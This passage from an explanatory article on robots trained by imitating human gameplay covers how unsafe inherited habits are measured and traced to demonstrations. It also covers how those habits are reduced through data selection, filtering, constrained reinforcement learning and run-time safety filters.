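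The benchmark tests vision-language models, which take in images and text, as planners in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards. At each step, the model chooses one of 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cupboard or placing one object on another. Lu and colleagues either reminded the models about safety in general terms, told them to identify hazards before planning, or gave them a list of the exact safety conditions. The table shows results for two of the 16 models.

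| Model and safety prompt | Finished | Finished safely | Conditions met before risky steps | Conditions met after risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, identify hazards first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, exact conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
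| Gemini 2.5 Pro, identify hazards first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact conditions | 66.2% | 58.8% | 100.0% | 89.0% |

With only a general reminder, GPT-4o finished most tasks but did fewer than half of those safely. It usually turned things off afterwards but rarely dealt with a hazard in advance. It did much better when given the exact conditions, so its main problem was noticing hazards rather than planning around them. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may notice more hazards.

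These results don't show whether robots copy people's risky movements. If a planner leaves out the step of wiping a plate, the error is in the plan, because the benchmark's ready-made skills handle the movement. A policy trained on play could follow a perfect plan and still slam drawers.

The same kind of check could work for copied movements, though. To find out whether a robot had learned from Project Kitchen's players to let go of plates too early, a tester could count how often it releases a plate more than 2 cm above the counter. A force check would need to run continuously. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, when a LIBERO run exceeded a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted a single control step, so an occasional check would usually miss it.

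### How many trials it takes

Serious accidents should be rare even for a fairly careless robot, and rare events take many trials to measure. Suppose one policy has a hazard rate of $p_1$ per trial and another has a rate of $p_2$. The approximate number of trials needed for each policy is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the policies are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For hazard rates of 1% and 2%, the calculation is

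$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.0001} \approx 2{,}300$$

That is about 4,600 trials in total, in which the safer policy would cause about 23 unsafe events and the other about 46.

Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used five for each combination of task and policy. The table shows that tests of 10 to 50 trials reveal little about rare hazards. Its last column uses Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts.

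| Trials per policy | Chance of no unsafe events at a 1% hazard rate | Chance of no unsafe events at a 2% hazard rate | 95% upper limit on the hazard rate after no events | Events a second policy needs for a significant difference, if the first has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 26% | 5 |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 14% | 5 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 6% | 6 |

A team that sees no accidents in 50 trials can rule out a very dangerous robot, but not one that has an accident every 20 or 30 trials. A small test also can't show that two policies are equally safe. One policy could cause five accidents in 50 trials and the other none, and the difference still wouldn't be statistically significant.

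Small tests are imprecise even for common outcomes. NVIDIA calculates that if a policy succeeds in 63 of 70 trials (90%), its true success rate could plausibly be from 80.5% to 95.9%.

Testers can reduce the number of trials by making hazards more common. If edited scenes with hands near blocks raised the two hazard rates to 10% and 20%, about 200 trials per policy would be enough. The result would apply to those scenes and not to ordinary work, but that may be enough to test for inheritance. Testers can also detect differences with fewer trials by measuring something in every run, such as the robot's peak force or its closest distance to a person.

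Simulators make thousands of trials practical, but their errors can greatly increase the number of trials needed. Suppose a simulator reproduces 90% of real hazards and produces a false one in 2% of safe runs. Policies with true hazard rates of 1% and 2% would then appear to have rates of 2.9% and 3.8%. Telling them apart would take about 6,500 runs per policy, compared with 2,300 in a simulator without these errors.

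Shan and colleagues ran 2,000 LIBERO trials with policies trained with and without desktop games. If about 20% of runs broke a safety condition, as is typical, that would be enough trials to detect a rise to 24%. They would still need to repeat the training to rule out the possibility that the rise was due to chance.

### Tracing a habit to its demonstrations

Once testers find an unsafe habit, they can look for the demonstrations that caused it. The most direct method is to remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and test it again, but repeating that for every demonstration would take too long. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining, by calculating how the policy would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training.

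Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, applied this idea to what a robot achieves over a whole run. They record $m$ test runs and estimate each demonstration's influence on success as

$$I(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\tau_i$ is a test run and $T$ is the number of steps in each. The term $\psi$ estimates how much the probability of the robot's action $a'$ in state $s'$ would rise with extra training on the demonstrator's action $a$ in state $s$. The result $R_i$ is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. A demonstration gets a low score if training on it mainly raised the probability of actions the robot took in failed runs.

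Agia and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that had to tuck a recycling bin under a container. The demonstrators slid the bin in two-thirds of the recordings and lifted it into place in the rest. Before testing, the team redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change that the robot couldn't see and that made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. The method traced those failures to the sliding demonstrations. New policies trained on demonstrations chosen using the scores succeeded in 84–88% of runs.

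The robot's sliding closely resembles the way a robot might inherit a player's risks. Like a gamer's leap off a ledge, sliding worked for the demonstrators but stopped working when the physics changed. The failures couldn't have hurt anyone, but the experiment shows that a robot's bad choice can be traced to people who made the same choice under easier conditions.

In another test, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf. When a second book lay on top, the arm needed to pull the target book out vertically, but it often pulled horizontally and made the other book fall. The method traced this error to demonstrations in which horizontal pulls happened to have a white background, a case of causal confusion. Choosing demonstrations by their scores raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. Each success rate comes from only 25 runs, but the improvements are large enough that they are unlikely to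 be due to chance.

Ranking demonstrations by quality didn't solve the bin problem. The quality measures ranked sliding the bin higher because people did it more consistently, so policies trained on the chosen demonstrations kept sliding it and failing. Tesla's graders may have had the same problem with rolling stops.

A team could trace hazards instead of failures by setting $R_i$ to 1 for runs with an unsafe event and 0 for the rest. The demonstrations that raised the hazard rate most would then score highest. Agia and colleagues didn't try this, and it would work only if the test runs included some unsafe events. With a 1% hazard rate, 25 runs would have a 78% chance of including none, which is another reason to test in scenes that provoke the habit.

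Tracing a habit to gameplay would be harder. Agia and colleagues worked with at most a few hundred demonstrations per task, and scoring all of them took about as much computing as training the policy. *ATHENA* (2026) extends the approach to a large robot model, but it too scores robot demonstrations. Researchers would have to trace a habit from game clips through fine-tuning to pretraining on perhaps millions of recordings, each with a tiny influence. For a robot like General Intuition's, it may be more practical to score clips in groups, such as all those from one game, and then check the result by training a policy without them.

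## Removing unsafe habits from an imitating robot

Engineers can keep players' bad habits out of the training data, train them out of the policy, or block them while the robot is working. All three methods require someone to decide beforehand what counts as unsafe, and each has a drawback.

### Choosing the games

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents follow written instructions in video games and learned mostly from recordings of people playing. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja et al., 2024) lists training on violent or otherwise harmful behaviour among the project's risks. The team therefore avoided games with extreme violence, including some that were scientifically interesting. It also agreed on behavioural "red-lines" with DeepMind's ethics and safety teams and used no game that crossed them.

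These rules still allowed plenty of destruction. In Goat Simulator 3, one of the training games, the player is a goat and most quests involve causing havoc. The team's collection also included Teardown, in which players carry out heists in a world they can demolish.

*SIMA 2* (2025), the report on the next version, does not mention excluding violent games. Goat Simulator 3 is still in the training data, and the team scores combat as a skill, in tasks such as hunting a deer. The team filtered the recordings, but its stated purpose was to remove low-quality data. These choices matter little while the agent only plays games, but the report presents the work as a step towards controlling robots.

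Excluding violent games is easy, though it reduces the training data, and it probably won't prevent most robot accidents because players can learn to rush in nonviolent games too. In Wobbly Life, another SIMA game, players do odd jobs against the clock with floppy, hard-to-control characters. Engineers worried about carelessness could instead choose games by how heavily they penalise a crash, which would favour Euro Truck Simulator 2 over Grand Theft Auto V.

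### Collecting safer demonstrations

There is good evidence that more careful demonstrations can make a robot safer. *MobileH2R* (2025) trains a mobile robot to take objects from people's hands, using computer-generated demonstrations. The robot touched the person in 10.9% of trials when the demonstrations steered around future obstacles, and in 16.1% when they did not. It also succeeded slightly less often without this steering, so there was no trade-off between safety and success.

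This is close to the matched test for inheritance, because the researchers varied how careful the demonstrations were and measured a hazard. But a program generated the careless demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that robots inherit a player's taste for risk.

With human players, one option is to give them something to lose. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, present a simulator plug-in that gives the robot and every object a health score, starting at 100. Heat, liquid and rough contact reduce it. For contact, the damage at each moment is

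$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0)$$

Here $F_{\parallel}$ is the force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock, and $F_{\perp}$ is the remaining force, as in a squeeze. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each force counts. The object can withstand a load of $E$ without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it loses health above that. For a glass with $E = 50$, $\Lambda = 0.5$ and both weights equal to 1, a combined force of 40 newtons does no damage, while 90 newtons removes 20 points of health.

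Balaji and colleagues showed this damage live to people steering a simulated robot, who gave significantly safer demonstrations in several tasks. They also used the damage scores to make a policy learn less from the more damaging samples.

The designer has to decide in advance how fragile each object is. The scores also cover only objects and the robot, so they don't include injuries to people.

### Filtering the recordings that already exist

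Live feedback can't help with the millions of hours that people have already recorded. *SafeMIL* (2025) describes a way to filter a large unlabelled collection using a smaller set of recordings that someone has marked as unsafe. It trains a cost function to score groups of clips from the marked set higher than groups from the unlabelled set. Engineers can then discard high-scoring recordings or give them less weight in training. The method requires enough examples of recklessness but no written definition of it.

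Even a good filter will miss some risks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips show a dangerous shortcut, and a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly discarding 5% of the safe clips. That leaves 10 dangerous clips and 855 safe ones. A policy that matches those frequencies would take the shortcut about once in 87 opportunities, down from once in 10. If nearly everyone takes the risk, as in the Tesla stop-sign case, an accurate filter will discard nearly all the clips.

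Filtering demonstrations by a general impression of quality is unreliable. Agia and colleagues traced a robot's failures to particular demonstrations and found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse results than choosing at random. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) instead train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it, and train a classifier to tell its successful runs from its failures. They then use the classifier to choose which demonstrations to keep. This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points.

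Engineers could instead train the same classifier on safe and unsafe runs. The robot would have to cause some accidents first, so they would want to collect these runs in a simulator.

### Learning from collisions without copying them

Discarding every crash from the training data also discards information about where crashes happen. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep the crashes but don't let the policy imitate them. Their wheeled robot uses a laser scanner to reach a target without a map. The training data are simulated runs, some reaching the target and some ending in a collision.

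The method trains two kinds of network. The *critic* estimates how well things will turn out after each action, given a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for colliding. It learns from both sets of runs, and a chosen share of each training batch comes from collisions. The policy learns only from the successful runs, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{success}}}\Big[e^{\beta A(s,a)}\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

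This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each action. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, minus its estimate for the situation overall. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, so an action with an advantage of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0, and one with an advantage of −2 counts about 0.14 times as much.

This could help when a player takes a risk and happens to succeed. A gamer who squeezes past a table without touching it completes a successful run, and ordinary cloning copies it at full weight. If many similar attempts in the data ended in a collision, the critic should give the manoeuvre a low value and the policy should mostly ignore it. The Bleeding Edge team's preference fine-tuning kept or dropped whole runs, so it couldn't reject one bad move in a good run.

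Wang and colleagues report that their method reduced collisions without lowering the success rate, in simulation and on real robots. Plain cloning of the successful runs led to collisions in 13.1% of simulated trials. With the same kind of training as their method, the collision rate was 12.3% when only successes were used and 14.8% when crashes were added without separating their roles. These differences are small relative to the variation between training runs, so they are only weak evidence that adding crashes this way is harmful.

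The method needs examples of collisions, and someone has to define what counts as a collision and set its penalty. A scrape that isn't labeled as a collision would still appear in a successful run, and the policy could copy it. Actions with a poor advantage keep some weight, so this kind of training makes a habit rarer but may not remove it.

### A simulator learned from careful people

Engineers can also train a policy to avoid harm instead of relying only on demonstrations. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. In that study, an agent had to collect three apples in a small arena. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

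Standard reinforcement learning has to experience falls before it can learn to avoid them. Rahtz and colleagues moved that experience into a learned simulator:

1. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. Their recordings trained a model to predict what the agent would see after each action.
2. The model generated 500 short videos of random movement. A contractor drew a curve for each one, which rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.
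3. A reward model learned to predict the curves. The team then generated 200 more videos that this model rated especially high or low, and a contractor corrected its mistakes by drawing new curves.
4. In the real arena, the agent imagined 128 possible sequences of actions, chose the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out the first half and planned again.

The new method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times during training even in the best case. The new method's only falls during training were contractors' mistakes. However, its agent was less capable, eating an average of two apples while the standard agent ate all three.

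People had to recognise danger in a video rather than write a rule for it, which took 170 hours of work for one very simple arena. Raising the penalty for falling was not a good alternative. The standard agent gained one point for an apple and lost one for a fall, and it failed to learn the task when the team raised the penalty to 5 or 10. Even those penalties are far too small to reflect how much worse it is to break a robot than to respawn in a game.

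The agent learned from human recordings what each action does, not which action to choose, just as the force-sensing robot learned the effects of pressing hard. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a robot could use plastic cups to learn about dropping things before it handles porcelain ones, but they didn't test this.

### Training under a limit on harm

Newer methods apply explicit safety limits to full robot models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, start with a policy that learned by imitation in simulation, then improve it with reinforcement learning. Let $J_R$ be the average task reward per run, $J_C$ the average number of safety violations, and $b$ the limit on violations. The aim is

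$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b$$

Training turns this into a reward with an adjustable penalty:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big[J_C(\theta) - b\big]$$

The penalty $\lambda$ rises when the policy exceeds its limit on violations and falls when the policy is comfortably within it. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point of reward and causes 0.4 violations on average. The shortcut is worth taking while $\lambda$ is below 2.5. If the policy is still over the limit when $\lambda$ reaches 2.5, $\lambda$ keeps rising and the shortcut is no longer worth taking. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty, and Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting it this way worked better than using fixed penalties.

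Researchers tested the method on a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The table compares the policy before and after safety training, and includes a policy that received reinforcement learning for task success alone.

| Task | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning for success | Reinforcement learning with a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object: success | 43.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
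| Find an object: violations per run | 13.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object: success | 86.0% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Pick up an object: violations per run | 10.3 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up: success | 14.0% | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Find and pick up: violations per run | 14.0 | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the safety limit reduced violations by 84% compared with reinforcement learning for success alone, and by 73% compared with the original imitating policy. It didn't reduce success on any task. Training for success alone tripled the violations on the hardest task, so making a cloned robot more competent doesn't necessarily make it safer.

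The safer policy succeeded most often, so it wasn't just avoiding work. On impossible tasks, it tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, averaging 2.2 violations compared with 14.6 for the imitating policy.

The team had to name five hazards before training: getting stuck in corners, hitting things that had gone out of view, damaging fragile objects nearby, knocking down precariously balanced objects, and touching dangerous equipment. Each violation adds one to the count, so scraping a corner counts the same as knocking a knife off a table. A habit outside the five categories, such as slamming drawers, is not counted.

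The robot also had to practise among these hazards for 15 to 25 million simulated steps. When the team trained it in simpler rooms without them, violations on the first task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5%. Changing the colours of the surroundings during testing raised violations on the hardest task to 15.3 per run, so the limit didn't hold in a home that looked different.

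Zhang and colleagues based the limit on violations on what seemed achievable, not on what a household would accept. They set it at 20% of the violations that occurred under reinforcement learning for success alone. Halving the limit made the robot safer but may have slightly lowered its success rate. They also ran a policy on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they provide only videos as evidence, with no count of violations.

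A limit on the average number of violations can still allow a run with many of them. A robot that causes 200 violations in one run and none in the other 99 averages only two per run. Gao and colleagues note that neither this method nor a common alternative guarantees safety in any single run.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, address this by asking whether the robot can still avoid trouble from where it is. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in a safe state and negative in an unsafe one. The value of a state is

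$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0}\, \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

which is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives less weight to the distant future. A car two metres from a wall at 50 km/h has not hit anything yet, but its value is already negative because no driver could stop it in time.

Tayal and Nambi train a network to estimate this value for each action. The policy learns only from the task reward where the estimate is safely positive, and learns only to get back to safety elsewhere. On average across five navigation and arm tasks, the method reduced the cost of violations by 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

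The method also needs less labelling. A person marks each practice run as safe or unsafe, and a vision-language model rates every image on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. But because the ratings come from images, they probably wouldn't show when the robot grips something too hard.

### Overriding actions while the robot works

A run-time filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, without changing the policy. *AnySafe* (2025) describes one for robots that use cameras to see. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, $z$. The policy proposes an action, $a$, and a world model predicts the state that would follow, $z' = f(z, a)$. A learned value function, similar to Tayal and Nambi's, then estimates whether the robot could still avoid the unsafe state from there.

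*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that some filters respond to danger by adjusting the action, while others switch to a backup policy. The rule for a switching filter is

$$a_{\text{robot}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } V\big(f(z, a_{\text{policy}})\big) > 0 \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A policy trained on play might reach across a table in a way that would knock over a glass. A safety filter should predict the collision and take over while the arm can still stop. The habit remains in the policy, so it will output the same reach next time.

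Most filters of this type have a fixed definition of failure. AnySafe lets a user specify an unsafe state after training by giving the robot a picture of it, such as a cup lying on its side. Training uses images from the world model's data as examples of states that someone might want to avoid. A family could then protect a particular vase without retraining the robot. But a picture of an unsafe state, like a picture of a goal, can't easily express "too fast" or "too hard".

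The filter can also use only the information the encoder keeps. If the encoder produces the same numbers for full and empty cups, the filter can't tell them apart, so it will either let the robot tip a full cup or stop it from tipping an empty one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* calculates how often safe actions are indistinguishable from unsafe ones in this way. If 30 of 100 safe actions have the same numbers as an unsafe one, a filter that blocks every action that might be unsafe will block those 30 too.

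General Intuition's office robot would pose a similar problem. Once a chair leg leaves the front camera's view, a filter can keep the robot from hitting it only if the encoder retains information about where the leg was.

A filter can also fail because its world model makes a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tests filters with this problem on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm. It separately counts runs that succeed, runs that break a safety rule, and runs that do neither, so readers can see when a filter prevents accidents only by freezing the robot.

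Recognising a dangerous action is also easier than finding a safe one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) describes a filter for a simulated robot arm that tries out several movements in a copy of the simulation. If all of them are unsafe, the filter checks two fallbacks: lifting the arm straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object. It uses one of these if it would break fewer rules, but a walking robot has no equally simple fallback.

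The same approach can make practice safer for physical robots. *SafeMimic* (2025) has a mobile robot learn household tasks by watching a person and then practising by itself. The robot predicts whether each candidate action will fail. If it predicts that all of them will, it backtracks and tries again from an earlier point. Backtracking takes time and doesn't work for actions the robot can't undo, such as breaking a glass.

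Filters and safer training work well together. Gao and colleagues point out that constrained training reduces the number of unsafe actions a policy proposes, so the filter has fewer chances to miss one. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone treats safety as a preference to trade off, and adds explicit constraints at run time without retraining the model. Using both makes sense for a robot trained on gameplay, because its engineers may not know which habits it picked up.

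### Does filtering remove recoveries too?

People who defend messy data raise the serious objection that filtering can also remove examples of recovery. A clip of a player bumping into a wall and turning round shows both a mistake and its correction. If engineers delete it, the robot will still make mistakes but may never see how to recover from them.

The Bleeding Edge agent and the policies trained on play at a simulated desk offer anecdotal support for the objection, since they recovered from errors that defeated policies trained on cleaner data. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) offers firmer evidence that deleting recordings has drawbacks, although the faulty recordings in its tests had the wrong instructions attached and weren't unsafe. A real robot succeeded 73.8% of the time when trained on all the recordings, 78.8% after the team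 deleted those it had flagged, and 90.0% when the team corrected their instructions instead. After the deletions, the robot placed objects successfully only 40% of the time, which the paper links to having fewer examples of precise movement.

Rahtz and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they repeated their experiment without the recordings in which a contractor fell off the edge. The agent was about as safe as before. The result was the same in a second arena, where the danger was bumping into certain blocks. But in the first arena a fall ended the recording immediately, so the deleted recordings contained no recoveries from a fall. In both arenas, the recordings trained a simulator rather than a policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether an imitating robot would forget how to recover.

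Chen, Lessing and colleagues got better results by filtering their data, which also counts against the objection, at least for the last stage of training. They suggest that mixed data may still be useful in pretraining, so a team could pretrain on messy play and then fine-tune on careful demonstrations. This is risky if bad habits persist through fine-tuning as well as the Bleeding Edge agent's recoveries seem to have done.

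A better compromise might be to cut the mistake out of a clip but keep the recovery, so that the robot still learns how to correct the mistake. If a player knocks over a cup ten seconds into a recording and stands it up four seconds later, engineers could give the movements that led to the knock zero weight in the cloning loss and leave the rest at full weight. With goal relabelling, they could discard every window that contains the knock and keep those that begin with the cup on its side and end with it upright.

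Cutting only the mistakes out of the play data requires someone to find the moment when each one began, which is much more work than marking a whole clip as unsafe. To find out whether the extra work is worthwhile, a team could train three policies: one on all the play, one without the clips that contain accidents, and one with only the mistakes cut out. The team would test each policy from ordinary starting positions and awkward ones, such as with the robot's gripper against a wall or a cup already tipping, and count the accidents and recoveries.
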